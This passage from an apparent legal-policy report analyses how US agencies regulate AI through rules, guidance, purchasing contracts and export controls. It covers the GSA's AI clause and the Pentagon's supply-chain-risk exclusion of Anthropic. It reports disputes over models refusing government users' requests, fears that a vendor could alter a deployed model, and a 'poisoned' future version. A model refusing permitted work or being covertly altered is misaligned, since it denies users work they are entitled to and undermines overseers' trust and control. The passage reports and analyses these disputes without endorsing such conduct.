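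By 2029 training methods have improved, and 12 of the 20 models that pass the test used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The rule remains valid, because courts judge an agency's reasons on the record it had when it acted. Anyone can petition the department to amend the rule. Courts seldom overturn a refusal, but they are more willing to when the facts that justified the rule no longer hold. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit told the Agriculture Department to justify its refusal properly or start a new rulemaking, after a study the department had funded undercut its rule on devices for training show horses.

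To lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the Commerce Department would have to propose the change, take comments and meet the *Fox* standard. The new test results supply a good reason. Reliance is harder to address, since some companies will have planned their training runs to stay below 10²⁶. The department could exempt runs already under way, or explain why it won't. If it wanted to abolish reporting instead, it could not justify that just by showing that the 10²⁶ threshold had failed. Like the auto safety agency, it would have to consider the obvious alternative, which here is a lower threshold or a trigger based on the test itself.

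Either change could take a year, so the department might prefer a threshold that updates automatically. If it had evidence that the computation needed to pass the test halves every year, the rule could set the threshold at 10²⁶ × (½)ᵗ, where *t* is the number of years since the rule began. The threshold would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years and about 6 × 10²⁴ after four. The public would comment once, on the formula, and afterwards anyone could calculate the current threshold.

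The department would have to defend a forecast as well as a measurement. If the computation needed fell by only a quarter each year, the right figure after four years would be about 3 × 10²⁵, and the formula would give about a fifth of that. Commenters would surely raise this. The department could answer by setting a floor, or an expiry date that forces it to review the evidence again.

The agency could also tie the threshold to fresh test results each year, to follow the technology more closely. It could do this without a new comment period only if the rule fixes the test and the method of calculation in advance. If staff have to choose new tests or decide which results count, each new threshold starts to look like a new legislative rule. But a fixed test can become too easy, as METR found with its own tasks. Any falling threshold also carries a risk under *Corner Post*, because a company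 that first has to report in the fourth year would have six years from then to challenge the formula.

### How fear of review shapes rules

Officials answer almost every comment out of caution, and they lengthen the rest of a rule's explanation for the same reason. The Court tried to discourage this in *Seven County*, writing that "[b]revity should not be mistaken for lack of detail" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*). But *Ohio v. EPA* still gives officials good reason to write the extra pages.

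Agencies can also reduce the risk of losing in court by regulating less. If the Commerce Department covers only initial training, it needs less evidence about later training or about computation when a model is used. This fails if the omission defeats the rule's purpose, because the department would then have ignored an important aspect of the problem. Agencies often state that each provision can stand alone, hoping that a court will strike down only the faulty one.

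Fear of court review also pushes the department toward numerical thresholds. A duty for "models capable of serious harm" would stay relevant as methods change, but the department would have to justify its reading each time it applied the phrase, and companies could complain that they had no warning. The department can defend a threshold of 10²⁶ with one set of test results when it issues the rule, but the number is more likely to be wrong two years later.

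Courts apply the same test to repeals, so an agency also needs a careful record to remove an outdated rule. For example, a hospital may have chosen its software using the 31 facts that the health department required software companies to publish. The hospital could ask a court whether the department properly considered keeping the most useful facts before repealing the requirement. If the hospital won, it would need the court to vacate the repeal, because an order protecting only the hospital would not obviously make software companies publish the facts again.

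## Can guidance take the place of AI rules?

An agency that doesn't want to spend a year building a record can publish guidance instead, since section 553 doesn't require public comment on guidance. But if the Commerce Department announced that an existing record-keeping law covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could argue in court that the announcement is a legislative rule, and unlawful because the department issued it without taking comments.

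### How courts tell guidance from a rule

Guidance comes in two kinds. An interpretive rule explains what the agency thinks an existing law means. A policy statement explains how the agency plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will investigate first.

The leading test for interpretive rules comes from *American Mining Congress v. MSHA* (1993). A regulation already required mine operators to report diagnoses of certain lung diseases. The mine safety agency sent out letters explaining that a chest X-ray at or above a set score on an international scale counted as a diagnosis. The D.C. Circuit asked four questions:

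1. Without the document, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
2. Did the agency publish it in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding rules?
3. Did the agency invoke its general power to make law?
4. Does the document effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the document is a legislative rule. The court answered no to all four and upheld the letters, though it later gave much less weight to where a document is published.

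If the existing law in the Commerce Department's example required records of "large training runs", the department could enforce it without the announcement, which favors treating the announcement as interpretive. The 10²⁶ threshold is harder to defend because nobody could derive it from the word "large". In *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996), the Agriculture Department read a regulation requiring strong animal enclosures to require an eight-foot fence around dangerous animals, and cited a dealer in lions and tigers whose fence was six feet high. The appeals court in Chicago held that nobody could derive eight feet from a requirement of strength, so the department should have taken comments. The mine safety agency's number was easier to defend because it came from an established medical scale.

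Courts reviewing policy statements mainly ask whether the document binds anyone. The FDA announced that it would act against corn with more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison made by mold. The agency called this enforcement policy, but it expected producers to seek exceptions if they exceeded the limit. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the limit was a legislative rule. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the same court struck down air pollution monitoring guidance that officials treated as settled, even though the guidance ended with a standard disclaimer.

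Pressure to comply with guidance does not by itself make it a binding rule. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), coal companies argued that they had to follow EPA guidance on water pollution to get permits. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote the opinion rejecting their challenge. He considered legal effect the most important factor, and state officials and companies could lawfully ignore the guidance.

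### Changing an interpretation without comment

In 2006 the Labor Department advised the Mortgage Bankers Association that typical loan officers had no right to overtime pay. In 2010, under a new administration, it reversed that advice without taking comments. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the department because the court's own doctrine required comments on such changes.

In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement that an agency take public comments before significantly changing its interpretation of a rule. The APA defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency must use the same procedure to change a rule as to make one. Since the Department of Labor didn't need comments to issue its interpretation, it didn't need them to change it.

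The Court pointed out that companies still have some protection. The *Fox* standard applies to such reversals, and Congress can protect people who relied on the old interpretation. For example, employers have a defense in some wage cases if they followed the Labor Department's written advice in good faith. AI developers have no comparable general defense.

Congress can cancel guidance too. In 2018 it used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on discrimination in car loans.

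### Planned changes to medical devices

The maker of an AI program that reads chest X-rays may want to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires another submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress let the agency approve planned changes in advance, so a company can make them without another review if it follows its approved plan.

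The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The plan for the X-ray program might require the retrained version to find at least as many tumors as the original in a fixed set of images.

This guidance would probably survive a lawsuit. The duty to seek approval and the option of a plan both come from existing law, so the FDA could approve or reject plans without the guidance. The agency accepted a plan for heart ultrasound software in 2020, before Congress wrote the option into law. The legal risk would grow if reviewers rejected every plan that departed from the recommendations. No company appears to have sued, and companies have little reason to, because the plans let them file fewer submissions.

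The guidance, however, took 20 months to go from draft to final version, more than twice as long as the health department's rule on predictive tools took to go from proposal to final rule. This is partly because a 1997 law generally requires the FDA to involve the public before it puts important guidance into effect. The agency can skip that step when it isn't feasible or appropriate. In January 2026, without first publishing a draft, it loosened separate guidance on software that advises doctors.

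The FDA reissued its guidance on planned changes in August 2025, after the change of administration, with limited revisions. The guidance implements a statute that is still in force, and it makes regulation easier for companies, so the new administration had little reason to withdraw it.

### Guidance on hiring software

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against job discrimination. It began an AI initiative in October 2021 and published guidance on software and disabled job applicants in May 2022. In May 2023 it issued a second document, on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics.

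The 2023 document explained how to check a hiring test for unequal results. In one example, an algorithm scores a personality test and passes 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The Black applicants' pass rate is half the white applicants' rate, below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies have used as a rough warning sign since 1978. The EEOC called that ratio a rule of thumb. It also warned that an employer could be responsible for a discriminatory test designed by an outside vendor.

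Both documents explained existing duties. Guidance was the strongest form available to the EEOC under Title VII, because Congress never gave it power to issue substantive rules under that law. A federal appeals court relied on this limit in *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), when it blocked guidance about criminal records in hiring, which the commission's staff had to follow. The AI documents were more tentative, and nobody appears to have challenged them. They would have carried limited weight in a lawsuit. *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the FTC from the technology policy group TechFreedom, cites a 2001 decision that discounted other EEOC guidance partly because it had not gone through notice and comment.

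The commission removed both documents from its website in January 2025, about a week after President Trump returned to office. Repealing the health department's AI duties took about ten months of notice and comment.

Employers no longer have the guidance to explain the law, but Title VII still covers hiring practices with unjustified discriminatory effects, and applicants can sue over them. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Federal enforcement became less likely after the President told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects. No study appears to have measured how many employers changed their tests because of the guidance.

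### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of some AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which criticized that law and directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws he considered too burdensome. An executive order generally can't override state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, describes this order as instructions meant to make state laws easier to override later.

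The President gave the FTC 90 days to explain in a policy statement when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The Commerce Department had the same deadline to list "onerous" state laws. Both agencies missed the deadline and still had not finished by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1 to publish a proposed policy statement, 202 days after the order. The agency's theory is that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer their systems can give. A company could therefore deceive consumers by secretly training a model to pursue some other aim, such as correcting what the company sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that ordinary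 mistakes caused by the technology's limits would not count as deception. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently. The agency's announcement (FTC 2026) adds that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

The FTC's proposed statement could qualify as a policy statement if it only describes cases the agency might bring, since the agency would still have to prove deception each time. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that the FTC is going further and trying to create a new category of deceptive practice for the whole industry. The FTC would need the slower rulemaking procedure of section 18 to do that. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy office, also notes that the claim about secret training rests on a single news report of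 an employee's remarks.

The claim about state law is much weaker. Federal law can override a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Under Sayyed's reasoning, a company could satisfy both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and telling consumers that it had done so. The International Center for Law & Economics, a market-oriented research group, knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey federal law as well. The FTC could still argue that state laws encourage hidden adjustments that companies would struggle to disclose fully.

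A court would probably give the FTC's opinion little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's view that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits. The FDA had announced that view in the introduction to a rule without letting states comment on it. The FTC, by contrast, did take comments, as TechFreedom had urged in March. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had objected in 2024 to an earlier FTC document, saying it made "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

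Opponents asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal during the comment period. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that the agency has no authority to override state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, also raised free-speech objections. The Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives no effective date. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court has ruled on the FTC's theory. A direct challenge would almost certainly fail because the proposal is not final agency action.

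The President also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The next day, its chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to start considering one (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But the FCC's 90-day period to act begins only when the Commerce Department publishes its list of state laws, and the FCC does not appear to have opened a proceeding.

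People sometimes confuse it with an FCC inquiry that began in September 2025, before the order. That inquiry mainly concerns local obstacles to building communications networks, but the FCC also asked whether state AI laws might prevent companies from offering telecommunications service. More than 20 state attorneys general objected. They argued that the FCC lacks the authority and that its notice was too vague under the APA to support any action, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain from Preempting State AI Laws*.

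The President wants the FCC to set a disclosure standard that binds developers, which guidance could not do. Such a standard has to be a legislative rule, and the FCC would need a statute that covers AI to issue one. The FCC's main statute covers telecommunications services. The law firm DWT (2025) thinks AI is more naturally classed as an "information service", which the FCC has no power to regulate in this way. Bullock reports that even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports overriding state AI laws, thinks the FCC is very unlikely to succeed.

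Bullock expected the order's funding provisions to influence states more than the FTC's statement would. The President told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. More than $21 billion could be at stake, according to estimates. A poor rural state might drop an AI bill rather than risk a long lawsuit over its grant, though California could more easily wait one out.

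Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one in May 2026, after the AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The federal campaign may have contributed, but the governor had criticized the law since signing it, so it's hard to say how much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were still passing AI laws six months after the order.

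| Agency action | Time to issue | Legal force | Effect in practice | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, planned device changes | 20 months from draft to final | None of its own; explains a 2022 law | Strong, because companies need FDA approval | Reissued in August 2025 |
| EEOC, hiring software | 7 and 19 months from the start of the initiative | None of its own; explained existing law | Unmeasured | Removed in about a week |
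| FTC, AI accuracy | 7 months to a proposal; not final after almost a year | None | Lawyers are advising clients to review their systems | Not yet tested |
| FCC, disclosure standard | No proceeding under the order | Would need a legislative rule | None yet | Not yet tested |

### Does guidance bind in practice?

Critics of guidance argue that companies obey it because defying an agency costs too much. Suppose a company would pay $100,000 to follow the FTC's statement. Ignoring it would raise the chance of an investigation by five percentage points, and an investigation would cost $5 million in legal fees. The expected cost of ignoring the statement is 0.05 × $5 million, or $250,000, so complying is cheaper even if the company is certain it would win in court. If every company makes the same calculation, no judge reviews the FTC's theory.

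Law firms began advising clients on the FTC's proposal before it was final. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls policy statements the least binding form of guidance but still recommends a careful review of AI tools and disclosures. Law firms earn money from such reviews, so their advice is better evidence of concern than of changed behavior. EFF fears "jawboning", in which officials use a vague threat of enforcement to get changes they could not lawfully order.

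Defenders of guidance usually argue that the legal risk exists with or without it. The EEOC could have brought a case over a discriminatory hiring test without publishing anything, and employers would have had less warning. Small companies gain the most from a free explanation because they are less able to pay lawyers for one. Strauss argued in *The Rulemaking Continuum* (1992) that published guidance also restrains an agency's own staff, who might otherwise apply different interpretations. If courts required comments on all guidance, agencies might publish less of it and surprise companies with enforcement.

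That defense works well for the EEOC documents, which mostly applied familiar law to new software. It works less well for the FTC's proposal, because a new theory of deception can increase the enforcement risk it describes.

How much companies feel bound by guidance also depends on their relationship with the agency. Parrillo interviewed 135 people, mainly officials, industry lawyers and advocates, for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that pressure to follow guidance was especially strong where companies needed an agency's approval or dealt with it repeatedly. A device maker that ignores the FDA's recommendations may wait months longer for approval, while an employer needs no approval to use a hiring test. Officials often refused exceptions because they wanted to treat companies consistently or had no time to consider each request, and less often to avoid rulemaking.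 The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act and British regulators' codes can create similar pressure.

Guidance creates no duties, and no federal statute expressly requires companies to report large training runs. Guidance therefore could not replace the Commerce Department's stalled rule on reporting them.

An agency can answer some critics of guidance by voluntarily taking comments on it. Courts may also give such guidance more weight. TechFreedom points out that in 2010 an appeals court deferred to FTC interpretations partly because the agency had used notice and comment when it didn't have to. But reading and answering comments carefully takes up much of the time that guidance was supposed to save.

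## Can government purchasing take the place of AI rules?

Unlike guidance, a contract binds the company that signs it, and section 553 doesn't require an agency to take comments on the terms. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, used contract terms to write duties for companies that sell AI to the government. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its purchasing powers to exclude Anthropic after the company refused a contract term.

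### The contracts exception

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies challenged minimum wages that the Labor Department had set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, reasoning that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and the terms on which it buys. Congress wrote the contracts exception into the APA six years later.

But a new standard clause can cost vendors as much as a regulation, and Congress later gave them some protection in procurement law. Section 1707 of title 41 covers purchasing policies, regulations, procedures and forms that concern the spending of appropriated funds and either significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. The agency must publish the text or a summary in the Federal Register, take comments for at least 30 days, and normally wait 60 days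 from publication before the policy takes effect. Officials can waive these steps in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but the policy is then temporary and they must take comments afterwards. Unlike section 553, section 1707 doesn't require the agency to publish a statement of its reasons.

Agencies have found two faster methods. One is a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations for a whole group of contracts. The government's purchasing rules have traditionally told agencies to propose a change to the regulation if they need a permanent deviation. The Trump administration has instead used deviations before rulemaking on a large scale. The President called for an overhaul of federal purchasing rules in April 2025, and agencies put new text into use through deviations. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with four proposed rules, according to Law360's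 *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. In a memo on its part of the overhaul, GSA (2026) allowed deviations to add any language that an executive order or a White House budget office memorandum requires.

The other method is a "refresh" of the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of standing contracts for commercial products. GSA revises the standard terms and sends existing vendors a "mass modification" to accept. A vendor that refuses risks losing its place in the catalog.

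Section 1707 has no express exemption for either method. A vendor could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears procurement disputes, and argue that an expensive clause is a purchasing policy whatever GSA calls it. But the vendor would be suing its own customer, which helps explain why agencies can use these methods with little risk.

### The budget office's memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to buy and use AI through memoranda, which bind agencies but not companies. In April 2025 it issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them. A system is high-impact if, for example, an agency bases its decisions about who receives a benefit mainly on the system's output. M-25-22 directs agencies to prevent vendors from training commercial models on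 nonpublic government data without consent, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and favor American products.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out Executive Order 14319, President Trump's order against "woke AI", by requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

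The memoranda affect companies once an agency turns them into contract terms. An agency that buys a system to screen benefit claims needs to know how the system works to complete the impact assessment, so it requires the vendor to supply that information. GSA's first draft clause included this requirement and also required vendors, on request, to carry out any AI directives that the budget office issued during the contract, "to the maximum extent possible". That would have let the White House change a vendor's duties without a new negotiation or comment period.

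Memoranda are also easy to replace. President Biden's budget office took public comments on a draft of its 2024 memorandum on AI use, but the next administration replaced the final version within three months of taking office.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA released its draft clause on March 6, 2026, and gave vendors two weeks to comment. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA used the comment process for a Schedule refresh instead of notice and comment, and planned to include the clause in a refresh expected in late March or April. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) adds that GSA meant the clause to cover all existing Schedule contracts as well as new ones. On that timeline, a nine-page draft would have become binding on much of the government's AI supply within about two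 months.

The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained several terms that would have been controversial in any regulation. Vendors would have been limited to American AI with no foreign-developed components. They would also have had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and ensure that the systems did not refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. A developer that trains its model to decline certain tasks would have had trouble agreeing to this, although GSA said it was not requiring anyone to retrain a model.

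After vendors asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later refresh (GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*). On June 17 it published a revised draft in the Federal Register, with comments due by August 3. That notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both. GSA also held listening sessions and received more than 75 comments.

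GSA chose to issue the clause as a deviation. It issued the final version on September 28, effective October 19, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled a refresh for November 6 to add the clause to the Schedule, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The agency has promised formal rulemaking with another comment period but has given no date, so the deviation remains its policy until it withdraws the clause or puts it into a regulation.

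| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases of language-model products; vendors' internal use generally excluded |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening based on the risk of foreign ownership | Foreign-control terms need not be passed down to fully open models |
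| Companies behind the vendor | Vendor answers for its AI provider | Duties passed down to developers, operators and others | Duties passed down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Neutral, nonpartisan" system | Ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of removing a failed system | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
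| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

Comments evidently changed the clause a great deal. The largest changes came after the first round, even though it was informal. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower license and its protection of vendors' intellectual property. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other changes, such as a chance for vendors to correct a violation before GSA ends their contract.

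Vendors still objected that the June draft reached too far. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the draft's duties would extend to developers with no government contract of their own. This was a serious problem for developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained model for anyone to use and may not know which contractors use it. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts that approach. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir and Microsoft also complained about the draft.

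Vendors did not get everything they wanted. GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time, whereas both drafts allowed suspension only for a problem the vendor could fix. Developers of open-weight models still don't get the exception for fully open models, whose training code and data are also public. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

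The clause took 227 days to go from the March draft to its effective date. The health department's rule on predictive tools took only 39 days longer to go from proposal to final version, not counting the extra time companies then had to comply. Purchasing lost most of its speed advantage once GSA decided to consult vendors properly.

GSA avoided the duty under section 553 to answer significant comments and defend its final terms in a published statement, though its June notice probably gave vendors as much time to comment as section 1707 requires. The agency said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. A developer that wants to know why GSA treated open-weight models differently has less to examine than it would after a rulemaking, and a court would have less to review.

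### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Defense Department AI contract permit "any lawful use", and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

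Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3, Hegseth signed formal decisions under two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
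| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | May sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | May sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where to sue | District court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
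| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Both statutes require the agency head to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s *Notice & Comment* blog described section 4713 as rarely used and contrasted it with ending the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that hostile suppliers might secretly plant faulty or malicious parts in military systems. Lin concluded that openly insisting on contract terms is quite different. The department argued that Anthropic's public hostility made future sabotage more likely, but she found nothing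 in the record to support that inference.

The department had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth said that no less intrusive measures were available, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any. Department regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth instead relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

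Lin found the decision arbitrary because the government's reasons kept changing and looked like a pretext. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then relied on the danger that a future version might be "poisoned". On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

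The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin treated his social media post as final agency action because it told companies to comply immediately. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before acting. She found that Anthropic was entitled to an order vacating the designation and barring its enforcement, but left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

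Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Because the statute refers to "any person," the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left officials unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

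He rejected the constitutional claims too. He considered the process fair because the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let it respond. He found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" can describe more conduct than "subvert". But both statutes require the finding about less intrusive measures, and the same Constitution applies in both courts. Lin and Katsas also saw the facts differently. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, while Katsas focused on restrictions the company had built in beforehand. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests even if it has no access to the model once it is installed.

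Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The statutory text supports a narrower reading than the majority's, because sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are all hostile acts, and courts often read a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" to cover only things like the examples before it. Almost every commercial AI model has built-in limits, so the majority's reading could let the department exclude nearly any AI vendor it distrusts. CCIA, a trade group that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

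A practical argument also supports the majority's position. A commander needs to know whether a system will work, whatever the vendor's motives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that a vendor of critical technology may keep control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That concern applies to other developers' models too. In California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of its kind, so the case for excluding this one company depends heavily on its built-in limits and the department's distrust.

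On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26, but the appeals court put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government does not appear to have appealed her August judgment.

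For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, but it can't make those contractors stop using Claude elsewhere. The Justice Department had already accepted in the California case that the designation did not cover contractors' commercial work or their work for other agencies, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

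### Companies that contracts can and cannot reach

Losing federal business can hurt a company well beyond the lost contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked about the risks of working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the FDA. Anthropic did not accept the term despite the threat.

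Suppose GSA put the training-run report into its clause, and 7 of the 12 developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations sold to the government. The clause would not apply to the other five. One of the seven might earn $10 million a year in profit from federal sales. That company would probably accept a report that costs $1 million, but if GSA also demanded safety tests that cost $30 million, the company would do better to stop selling to the government. Contract terms therefore work best when complying costs little compared with the business at stake, which makes them least effective against a company with few federal sales and a dangerous model.

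A vendor can also avoid applying the government's terms to its other customers. Anthropic supplied national security agencies with models, called Claude Gov, that differed from its commercial ones. A contract clause on accuracy or data handling can likewise change only the version the government buys. Selling one version to everyone is cheaper, so some terms will spread to other customers, but the contract doesn't require it.

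Agencies could try to write conditions that cover a vendor's entire business, but courts have been wary of this. When President Biden required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his purchasing powers. Another upheld the requirement, but that decision was later vacated as moot. A duty to report security failures in a model that the government uses would be much easier to defend than a duty to test every model the company trains.

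Purchasing is a reasonable way to control the government's own use of AI, where the agency knows what it needs and can test what it buys. But it can't stop a developer from releasing a model to the public. When the Commerce Department wanted two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls.

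## How did export controls come to govern the release of AI models?

Export controls require companies to get a government license before they send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department administers them for products with both civilian and military uses. Until 2025 the controls that affected AI dealt almost entirely with chips. In January 2025 the department adopted a control on AI models, and four months later promised not to enforce it. In June 2026 the department used a private letter to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. It could do all this without first taking public comments because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the APA.

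### The exemption in section 4821

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts the department's export-control functions from several APA provisions, including section 553, on rulemaking, and sections 701 to 706, on judicial review. The department can therefore put an export rule into effect without first proposing it, taking comments or waiting 30 days, and a company can't use the APA to challenge the rule in court as arbitrary. Congress had put a similar exemption in its 1979 export law.

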